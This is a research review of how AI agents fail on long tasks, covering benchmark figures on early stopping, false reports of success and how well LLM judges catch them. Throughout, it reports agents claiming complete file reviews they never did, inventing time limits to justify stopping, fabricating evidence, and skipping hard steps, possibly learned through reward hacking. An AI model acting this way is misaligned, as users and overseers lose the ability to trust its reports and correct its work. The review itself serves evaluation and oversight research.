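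Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes similar behaviour in later models. Claude Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6 had a context window five times as large, at a million tokens, but tended to stop early, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000. That is too far from the limit for the limit to explain it. The model may have learned to wrap up early when it had a smaller window, but this is a guess based on one researcher's experience.

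There is less evidence for low confidence. Redwood Research's author noticed that the models tended to skip the parts of a task they were most likely to get wrong, as we would expect from an agent with low confidence. But *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to build whole software projects, suggests overconfidence instead. It reports that a model trained to reason was especially prone to declaring its work finished too soon, and proposes that such models conclude from their own reasoning that their code works instead of running it.

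In the simulated physical tasks of *Done, But Not Sure*, 65% to 88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, came from agents that had made no measurable progress, so they weren't misjudging a nearly finished task. An agent may call the same "finish" tool whether it has given up or wrongly believes that it is done, so it is hard to tell the two apart from its actions.

Long tasks would produce more early stops even if agents were neither anxious nor overconfident, because a small chance at each step of wrongly deciding that the task is finished adds up over a long run. An agent that wrongly continues usually wastes one step and can correct the mistake at the next, but stopping ends the run, so the agent has no later step at which to correct it.

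### Training and product settings

Redwood Research attributes early stopping mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. If the grader can't easily check a difficult task, a model may score well by skipping the hard parts and writing a polished summary. Two observations fit this explanation. When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It also made up reasons to stop, such as time limits that didn't exist.

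These observations count against simple overconfidence, but they don't prove that the model knew its work was incomplete when it stopped, because the question may have prompted it to check for the first time. The author also used the models on unusually large, hard-to-check tasks, and estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

Pressure to save money may also lead agents to stop too early. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) collects reports of agents cutting work short, including one that opened 11 of the 80 files it had to review. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power. Aditya Singhal, an Amazon scientist, said that human graders had favoured long answers, and that developers then pushed models to be concise because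 long answers cost more. If they push too hard, models do less than the user asked. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with an experiment that tests it by varying the training.

In at least one case, much of the trouble lay outside the model. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints from that period to three changes in the product:

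- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. In one evaluation, this instruction lowered performance by 3%.

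Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20. They affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they can't explain the early stopping Redwood Research's author saw in Opus 4.5, where the problem was worse than in Opus 4.6.

### What a "premature termination" figure contains

An agent may stop early because it is waiting for a reply, saving space in its context window, avoiding a hard step or running at a low effort setting, but all of these cases are labeled as stopping early. Replying "continue" might get an agent that is waiting for a reply to resume, while one running at low effort needs a higher effort setting. Researchers could separate some of these causes by restarting a run from where it stopped and changing one condition at a time.

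An older comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, shows how misleading the share of failures labelled as stopping early can be. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers gave each of 63 failed runs one label. They labelled about a quarter of the 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 as premature abandonment, and half of the 32 by OpenAI's later o1. The label covers both agents that gave up halfway and agents that submitted an answer without checking it.

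Premature abandonment's larger share of o1's failures doesn't show that o1 gave up more often than GPT-4. Over a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of o1's. Excluding those failures, premature abandonment makes up roughly 40% of GPT-4's failures and 53% of o1's, which is a much narrower gap, and the samples are small.

METR's researchers add that the tasks o1 failed may have been harder. The two models also ran in different scaffolds. o1's scaffold generated six possible commands at each step and chose the best, which may have reduced repetition.

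## How often do agents say a task is done when it is not?

An agent that stops early can tell its user what it left undone. If it instead reports the task as finished, the user is worse off, because nobody has a reason to look for the missing work. Estimates of how often agents make these false reports depend on whether researchers compare the report with the state of the environment or with the agent's own trajectory.

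### Two ways to check a report

False success is a wrong claim about the result, while an overclaim is a wrong claim about the work the agent did. A run can contain either one without the other.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a software project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done." It had done all of this, so it did not overclaim, but the success was false because it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository and the pull request still showed conflicts.

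*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, includes a case where an agent overclaimed even though its program may have worked. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the agent had never run that version.

### False success in customer service

Advani's study of false success, published in June 2026, uses 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The agents came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their tasks were to change flights, handle shop returns or fix phone problems for a simulated customer.

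Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching each agent's closing message for phrases. Words such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest admission. Messages that fit both categories or neither counted as ambiguous. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success as a share of all runs |
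|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% | 6% |

Telecom accounts for 41% of the runs but hardly any of the 616 false successes, which lowers the overall rate to 6%. In the other two domains, about one run in ten ended in false success.

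Advani classified the messages only in failed runs, so we can only estimate how often a message like "your refund has been processed" is wrong. If all 4,538 successful airline and retail runs also ended with a claim of success, 601 of 5,139 claims were false, or about 12%. The share would be higher if some successful runs ended without a claim.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30% to 35%. A model with a high share could still mislead few customers if it rarely failed. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

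The phrase search works reasonably well. A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of its labels. But the search doesn't check whether the agent did the action it mentions. An agent may truthfully say it cancelled an order in a run that failed because of a different request.

The checker may also have marked some successful runs as failures. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 runs by Kimi K2.6 that the retail checker had graded. The experts disagreed with 11 of the verdicts, and in 8 of these the agent had done what the customer asked. In one audited task, a customer was cancelling two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker required the number 1628, which included the cancelled flights.

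All eight errors in the 112 runs were in runs graded as failures. If Kimi failed 22% of its runs, as the agents in Advani's retail data did, it had about 25 failures, and about a third of them were graded wrongly. The airline tasks may have similar faults. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, although the benchmark's successor may have corrected some of them.

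### Why telecom is different

Advani suggests that false success is rare in telecom because the customer can check the agent's work. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated telecom customer has a phone and 30 tools for inspecting it or changing its settings. If the agent wrongly says mobile data works again, the customer can check the phone and object. Airline and retail customers have no tools, so they cannot check whether the agent issued a refund.

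The checker also differs between domains. In telecom, it tests only whether the problem is fixed. In the other domains, an agent can fail because of a small difference in the database or a number missing from a message, errors that neither the agent nor the customer is likely to notice.

The phrase search may also miss some telecom cases, because its phrases suit refunds and bookings and do not match a message such as "your data is working again". But this can explain only part of the gap. If every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, still less than half the share in airline or retail.

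Telecom is the only domain where the customer can check whether the task is done, and it has only 15 false successes, so Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis.

### The 75.8% figure from AppWorld

Advani also studied AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, where false success accounted for 75.8% of failures. An AppWorld agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so Advani did not need to interpret its wording. However, the runs come from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all far weaker than current models.

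The 75.8% also depends on which runs Advani counted. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result, and also excluded runs that ended without a status. The table uses the published counts for the two remaining designs to show how the share changes with other denominators.

| Denominator | Runs | Share that were false successes |
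|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a recorded status | 1,879 | 75.8% |
| Runs in which the agent recorded "success" | 2,014 | 71% |
| All failed runs, if every run without a status failed | 2,921 | 49% |
| All runs | 3,510 | 41% |

With unfinished runs included, false success makes up about half of the failures in AppWorld, similar to the share in airline and retail. But the agents failed far more often in AppWorld, so a much larger share of their claims of success were false.

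### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaims directly with a test called OverclaimBench. In each of five scenarios, which vary in size, an agent is told to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief that includes how it scoped its review.

| Scenario | Files that count | Size in tokens |
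|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure setup | 100 | 53,616 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 |
| Review of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 |

Twelve models each attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involve code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in software from the companies that made them, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

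A program counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file had appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the reports from those runs with the list of unread files.

| What the report did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
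| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 35.9% |
| Didn't disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% | 13.3% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the top two rows misleading. These reports account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs. The judge classified each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed complete coverage or had only failed to mention the gap.

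Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files but said it had read all of them, "not a sample". It missed one of the four defects the researchers had planted, which was in a file it hadn't opened.

A report can also mislead even if everything in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had read lines from only 136 of them. A reader could easily assume it had reviewed the rest. By contrast, in another run Claude Opus 5 stated that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap.

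The share of incomplete reviews that agents reported misleadingly ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed that the review was complete. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but failed to disclose the gap in 65.9%. A ranking based only on explicit false claims would therefore make Grok look much more honest than a ranking that also counts omissions.

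Leaving a file unread isn't necessarily a mistake. A good reviewer might search a large project for the riskiest parts and read only those. But that reviewer would have no reason to claim to have read everything, so the misleading reports are a clearer fault than the unread files.

Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents overclaim in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models.

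### Could the agents have run out of room?

Smyth and colleagues made sure every folder would fit in the context window of every proprietary model, to rule out lack of space as an explanation. Grok 4.6 has the smallest window, at 500,000 tokens. The proofs would fill 76% of it, and each of the other folders 27% or less. The other proprietary models have windows of at least 922,000 tokens.

The proof review is the least convincing case, because an agent also needs room in its context window for reasoning and tool calls. The security audit is much clearer, because the whole folder would fill only 3.5% of the smallest window. Claude Fable 5 still opened only 41 of the 100 files in one audit, said it had read "the full service source" and missed all four planted defects. Smyth and colleagues accept that context limits could have affected the open-weight models' behaviour.

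Loss of context can't explain the untouched files themselves, because the program counted a file as touched as soon as one of its lines reached the agent, even if the scaffold later removed that line from the input.

### Subagents and missed defects

Some agents can delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, which report back. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

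| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46% | 31% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

The third row is calculated from the published figures. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because the reviews that were still incomplete were more likely to be misleading. A user would still have received about a third fewer misleading reports, because more reviews were complete.

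Delegation also makes honest mistakes more likely. The main agent sees what its subagents report, but it may not see which files they skipped. If a subagent wrongly says it has read every file, the main agent may believe it and repeat the claim.

In the main test, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), though many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find.

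Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so false claims of a complete review don't cause the missed defects. But a user who believes such a claim may approve the work, when they could have asked for another review had they known that 113 proofs remained unread.

### False reports in ordinary coding

Inaccurate reports also occur outside tests. They account for 22.6% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in developers' sessions, but that count includes only cases where a developer objected. Yang and colleagues avoided this limit by sampling 435 work reports from real coding sessions and checking each claim against the session's records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one.

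This measure is broader than false success. In one session, an agent correctly created four to-do files but said the total had risen to 14 when it was actually 10. The measure counts a report with that kind of error the same as one that claims a failed repair worked.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 false claims from a separate set of cases in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. It misreported which actions it had taken, or when, in only 3.8%. In a typical case, a plugin passed an agent's test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that the real program would start normally, but the program still hung.

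These results appear to conflict with OverclaimBench, where agents often gave false accounts of their work. The difference may come from what users can notice. A developer soon finds out that a program hangs but cannot easily tell that the agent skipped a file.

Agents also leave out facts that a reader would need, and a check that looks only for false statements would miss these omissions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how well readers could answer questions about the state of a task from the agent's report and from the full record. For every agent tested, omissions accounted for more of the difference than any other cause.

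### Why LLM judges miss false success

In Advani's study, LLM judges, which many companies use to look for failed runs, were barely better than chance at identifying false success. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each estimated whether the agent had completed its task. The study measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. The highest score was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

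Advani thinks confident language misled the judges. When they compared false successes with honest failures, they usually rated the false successes as more complete, although neither had succeeded. But confident closing messages can't be the whole problem, because removing them raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving Sonnet the list of actions the task required produced a score of 0.63. Checker errors may also have lowered the scores, since a judge lost points whenever it accepted a successful run that the checker had marked as failed.

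A simple program that checks which words and word pairs appear in a run did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani reports that it found 72% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the runs, while the best judge found 13%. This second comparison understates how well the judge did relative to the program, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Flagging 10% of the judge's runs could find at most 22% of the false successes there.

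The AppWorld results are weak evidence of how well judges detect false success. Advani asked judges whether each agent had completed its task, but every run in that test had failed. A perfect judge would answer "no" each time and score 0.5, so the best judge's score of 0.54 doesn't show a weakness.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) shows that a judge's ability to detect faults depends on what it sees and what it is told to check. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A small Qwen model that saw only the request and the reply could not detect these faults, and flagged the original and faulty versions equally often. When given the full trajectory and told to check each step, it caught all 200 of these faults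 and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

The same judge was still poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of these promises every time but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Telling the judge to check the agent's actions evidently didn't make it compare the agent's claims with those actions.

Newer models can make this comparison when given suitable instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into separate claims and looks for the evidence behind each one. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether the report contained such claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The poor results in Advani's study therefore don't reflect a permanent limit of LLM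 judges, although Yang and colleagues tested a different kind of task.

### Mistake, habit or the appearance of success?

An agent may make a false claim because it is mistaken about the state of its work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tried to fix a database by adding code to create its missing tables, then said the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The agent learned this only after the user reported the same error again.

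An agent may also confirm that a task is done without checking, because successful customer-service conversations often end with a confirmation. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In some runs, the model described the proof one would normally expect to find, restating the faulty step in its correct form and saying that every step was justified, although the faulty step had no justification.

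A third possibility is that the agent tries to appear successful because its training rewarded polished reports of unfinished work. Redwood Research explains early stopping the same way. Smyth and colleagues consider this plausible but didn't test it. They point out that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by training its models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting they couldn't complete them. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. We can't tell whether the training helped without comparing these models to a version that didn't receive it.

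Advani's method can't distinguish these causes, because it compares the agent's claim only with the result. In OverclaimBench, an honest mistake is a less likely explanation, because the agent's own trajectory contains the evidence against its claim. An agent that opened one proof is unlikely to have miscounted and thought it had opened 240. Miscounting should be more common when only a few files are unread, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Some individual claims could still be mistakes, especially in runs with subagents.

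The errors also tend to overstate the agent's success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. We would expect this pattern from an agent that wants to look successful, but honest mistakes could also produce it. An agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will often keep working and discover its error, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will stop and report success.

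In AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. This doesn't fit the idea that agents make false claims mainly to avoid hard work. The evidence is weak, though, because the models are old and agents may be less likely to notice they have failed when a task looks easy.

Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence in 26% of failed terminal runs. Fabrication is harder to explain as a mistake about the state of the work, but it could still come from a habit of producing output that normally appears at the end of a task. In all of these studies, an agent acting from habit would write much the same reports as one trying to appear successful. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what the agent expects its grader to reward and see whether its reports change.

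## How far can the published shares be trusted?

Every published share depends on a person's or a model's judgement of what went wrong in failed runs. Researchers have tested this judgement most directly through failure attribution, the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that teams of agents had to research on the web or in files. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for each question, and these runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and last up to 130 steps.

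Each run has a label for the responsible agent and one for the decisive step, defined as

$$t^* = \min \{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \,\}$$

$\tau$ is the original run, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later actions adjusted to match. $Z$ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts identified this step by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed.

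In 2025, the best automatic methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. These figures are averages over runs in which the methods were given the correct answer to the question and runs in which they weren't. Random guessing would have found the right step 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way.

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) did much better in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their method, a model turns the log into a graph that links each agent's output to the later steps that reused it. A model then follows the links backwards and checks them against the log. The table shows accuracy when the judge doesn't see the correct answer.

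| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, with graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from better models, because Opus 5 found far more steps than GPT-4o even without the graph. The layout of the log also matters. When Bakish and colleagues just grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the short runs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%.

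On long runs, the best result in their comparison is only 17 of 58, which two earlier methods also reached. Their method came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of the short runs, but those runs average about nine steps, so a seven-step window covers most of a run.

Papers from November 2026 report further gains that don't fit into this table. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2026) improved on the strongest competing method by 37% on short runs and 14% on long ones, but these are relative gains, so a rise from 29% to 33% would count as 14%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions and beat them all, but it gave the judge the correct answers on Who&When.

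A judge that often picks the wrong step could still produce roughly correct totals if its errors cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this. On the long runs, all three of their methods attributed the most failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, as the human annotators had. But identifying the most error-prone of a few agents is much easier than estimating how often each one fails.

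### Runs with no single step to blame

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested whether failed runs on τ-bench, the customer-service test, contain a decisive step. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible.

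The other 89% may still have had a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because when an agent gives up too early, a correct action at that point could still save the run. The share therefore depends on the definition, and it also depends on the tasks. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it was 2% in retail tasks and 36% in airline tasks. Among GPT-4.1's failures in the newer telecom tasks, it was 87%.

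When no step had made success impossible, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end of the run. As a result, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. A language model did worse than this rule because it tended to choose an earlier cause. On one set, much of Mistral Small's apparent error came from this difference in what to label, since its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when the researchers told it to label the point of giving up.

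People can agree well when they share a precise rule. Luan and colleagues asked three annotators to mark the earliest point in a run where someone could usefully intervene. All three chose the same point in 74% of the 536 failures, and at least two did in 96%. The task may have been fairly easy, since in 71% of the runs only two or three recorded events came before the chosen point. The annotators agreed less on the main problem (kappa 0.62), and a fourth reviewer changed the set of categories assigned to 21% of the runs.

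*DoVer* (2025), which rechecked the Who&When labels, adds another reason for disagreement. A run can contain several attempts at the task, so more than one step could reasonably be blamed. Even with clearer instructions, GPT-5 found the labelled step only about 20% of the time.

Some newer tests avoid uncertain labels by planting errors in runs, but this can reward skill at finding planted errors rather than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined AFTraj, a test that mixes the two. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, because it was better at finding planted errors and worse at finding natural ones. A different mix would have changed the ranking. The audit also found clues that give away some answers in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) mentions that judges scored almost perfectly on that test's single-agent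 runs, but because of these clues, the scores may exaggerate how well the judges can diagnose real failures.

### Ninety-five failed runs, read again

Wang, Wen and colleagues reread 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 from Who&When and seven from the human-labelled part of the MAST data. For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure, then recorded how it spread and whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it.

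Anthropic's Claude annotated the trajectories. A separate copy read each one in full and filled in 38 fields, citing a step or line for each event, without seeing the Who&When labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues have no measure of how well Claude's records agree with human annotators'. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the runs.

Claude placed the fault at the same step as the human experts in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the median difference was three steps. Usually the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents only acted on it at the step the experts labelled. When Claude chose a later step, the agents had mostly repaired the labelled error and then failed for another reason.

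Claude looked for the first fault in the chain, while the experts looked for the first step whose correction would have saved the run, so the 37 earlier faults don't show that the human labels are wrong. But an engineer who adds a check on the labelled step might catch the bad action and leave the false assumption in the plan, where it could cause the next bad action.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received this evidence and didn't act on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs.

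The sample contains only failed runs, so the 88% figure can't be read as the share of evidence of their errors that agents generally ignore. When an agent acts on such evidence and fixes the problem, the run often succeeds and is left out of the sample. This selection also helps explain why none of the responses in these 95 runs fully removed an error. Hindsight may also make the evidence look clearer than it was at the time.

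Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs, without relying on Claude's judgement, and found that a content filter had stopped 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%). In these runs, the model provider refused a request from the agent in charge, which crashed the run. In 25 of the 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

In 21 of those 25 runs, the experts blamed an agent other than the one in charge. That agent may well have made a serious mistake before the crash, and nobody knows whether the team would have recovered, but the scaffold produced the answer that failed the test. A method that scores well on these runs matches the experts' labels, but it may not have identified why the runs ended.

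The reread runs also show that a symptom is a poor guide to its cause. Claude gave 44 runs the MAST label "incorrect verification". Of these, 16 began with a bad decision, 16 with invented information, six with a coordination fault such as a garbled task description, four with a misread observation and two with a faulty brief. A stricter checking agent might help with all of them, but it would need to check different things depending on the cause.

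### Bug reports and research papers

Where researchers look for failures can change the result more than their choice of annotator. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) applied the same categories to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers report and fix software problems. The table compares the two sources on four of the six abilities that a failure could involve.

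| Ability involved | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out actions, such as calling a tool or running code | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Learning, including knowledge and memory | 19.9% | 4.1% |
| Monitoring and correcting its own work | 12.6% | 11.6% |

A few unusual projects don't explain the gap of 48 percentage points in the first row. When the researchers resampled whole projects and papers, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 41 to 56 points. Failures of outside tools and services alone made up 26.3% of the GitHub records and 2.8% of those from papers.

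Li, Bahsoon and Chen treat this as a difference in what each source makes visible, and they don't claim to measure how common the failures are. That seems right, because a failed tool call leaves an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan may leave only a disappointing result, which people have less reason to report. Researchers often fix broken tools before they start and choose tasks that test reasoning.

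The category for carrying out actions includes failures that no agent could have avoided. It counts a valid request to a service that is down as the same kind of failure as a request with a wrong argument that the agent invented. In the largest group of GitHub records, where an action failed while the agent was working, 61% of the failures came from outside the agent.

The labelling rule also affects the share of failures attributed to invalid tool calls. These calls almost disappear from Barke and colleagues' results because their rule excludes errors the agent recovered from, but on GitHub a bad call can count even if the agent recovered. Both results can be correct, but neither gives the share a company should expect among its own agents' failures.

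### How many runs does a taxonomy need?

Researchers usually stop adding categories when further reading turns up nothing new, a point known as saturation. None of these studies establishes how many trajectories are needed to reach it. Cemri and colleagues stopped after 150, while the review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes failure studies based on 120 to 10,000 trajectories.

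The number depends on how rare a failure researchers want to catch. If a failure occurs in a share $q$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - q)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, researchers need to read 59 runs if it occurs in 5% of them and 299 if it occurs in 1%. With 150 runs, they would have a 78% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of them. Real samples need to be larger, because runs from the same system tend to fail in similar ways. Researchers also have to recognise the failure when they see it.

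Li, Bahsoon and Chen made the most direct check. They fixed their list of 65 types, then collected 69 failures from 12 later papers. All but one, "context collapse", fitted the list. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 69 the true share of failures that don't fit could be as high as about 8%, and they don't claim saturation. The list also includes catch-all types, one of which holds 6.4% of the GitHub records, so a failure can fit the list without the label explaining much.

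Pitre and colleagues tested their taxonomy of debate failures by having annotators describe what had gone wrong in 200 debates before seeing the categories. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% matched a detailed category and 98.1% matched a broad one. We would expect a higher figure for the broad categories, since vaguer categories can cover more.

A list of failure types that is complete for one kind of system may miss many of the failures in another. Li, Bahsoon and Chen estimate that 63% of their GitHub records belong to types that have no counterpart in MAST. Collecting more MAST trajectories from the same seven teams would add few of these missing types.

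### Good work that fails and bad work that passes

A study of failed runs relies on a checker to identify them, and some checkers are faulty. The retail checker may have caused about a third of Kimi K2.6's recorded failures. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, also has faulty tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training.

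Checker errors distort the failure shares more as agents improve. Suppose that agents do a share $p$ of the tasks correctly, and that the checker rejects a share $f$ of this correct work but never accepts bad work. The share of recorded failures that are really successes is then

$$\frac{pf}{pf + (1 - p)}$$

If the checker rejects 5% of correct work, these false failures make up about 5% of the recorded failures of an agent that does half its tasks correctly, and 31% for an agent that does 90% correctly. An annotator who must give every recorded failure a cause will invent one for nearly a third of the second agent's failures.

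Faulty tests could also affect conclusions about ability. If a test rejects the correct solution, a model will fail the task on every attempt, just as it would if the task were beyond its ability. Some of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5 failed five times out of five in Mehta's study may have faulty tests.

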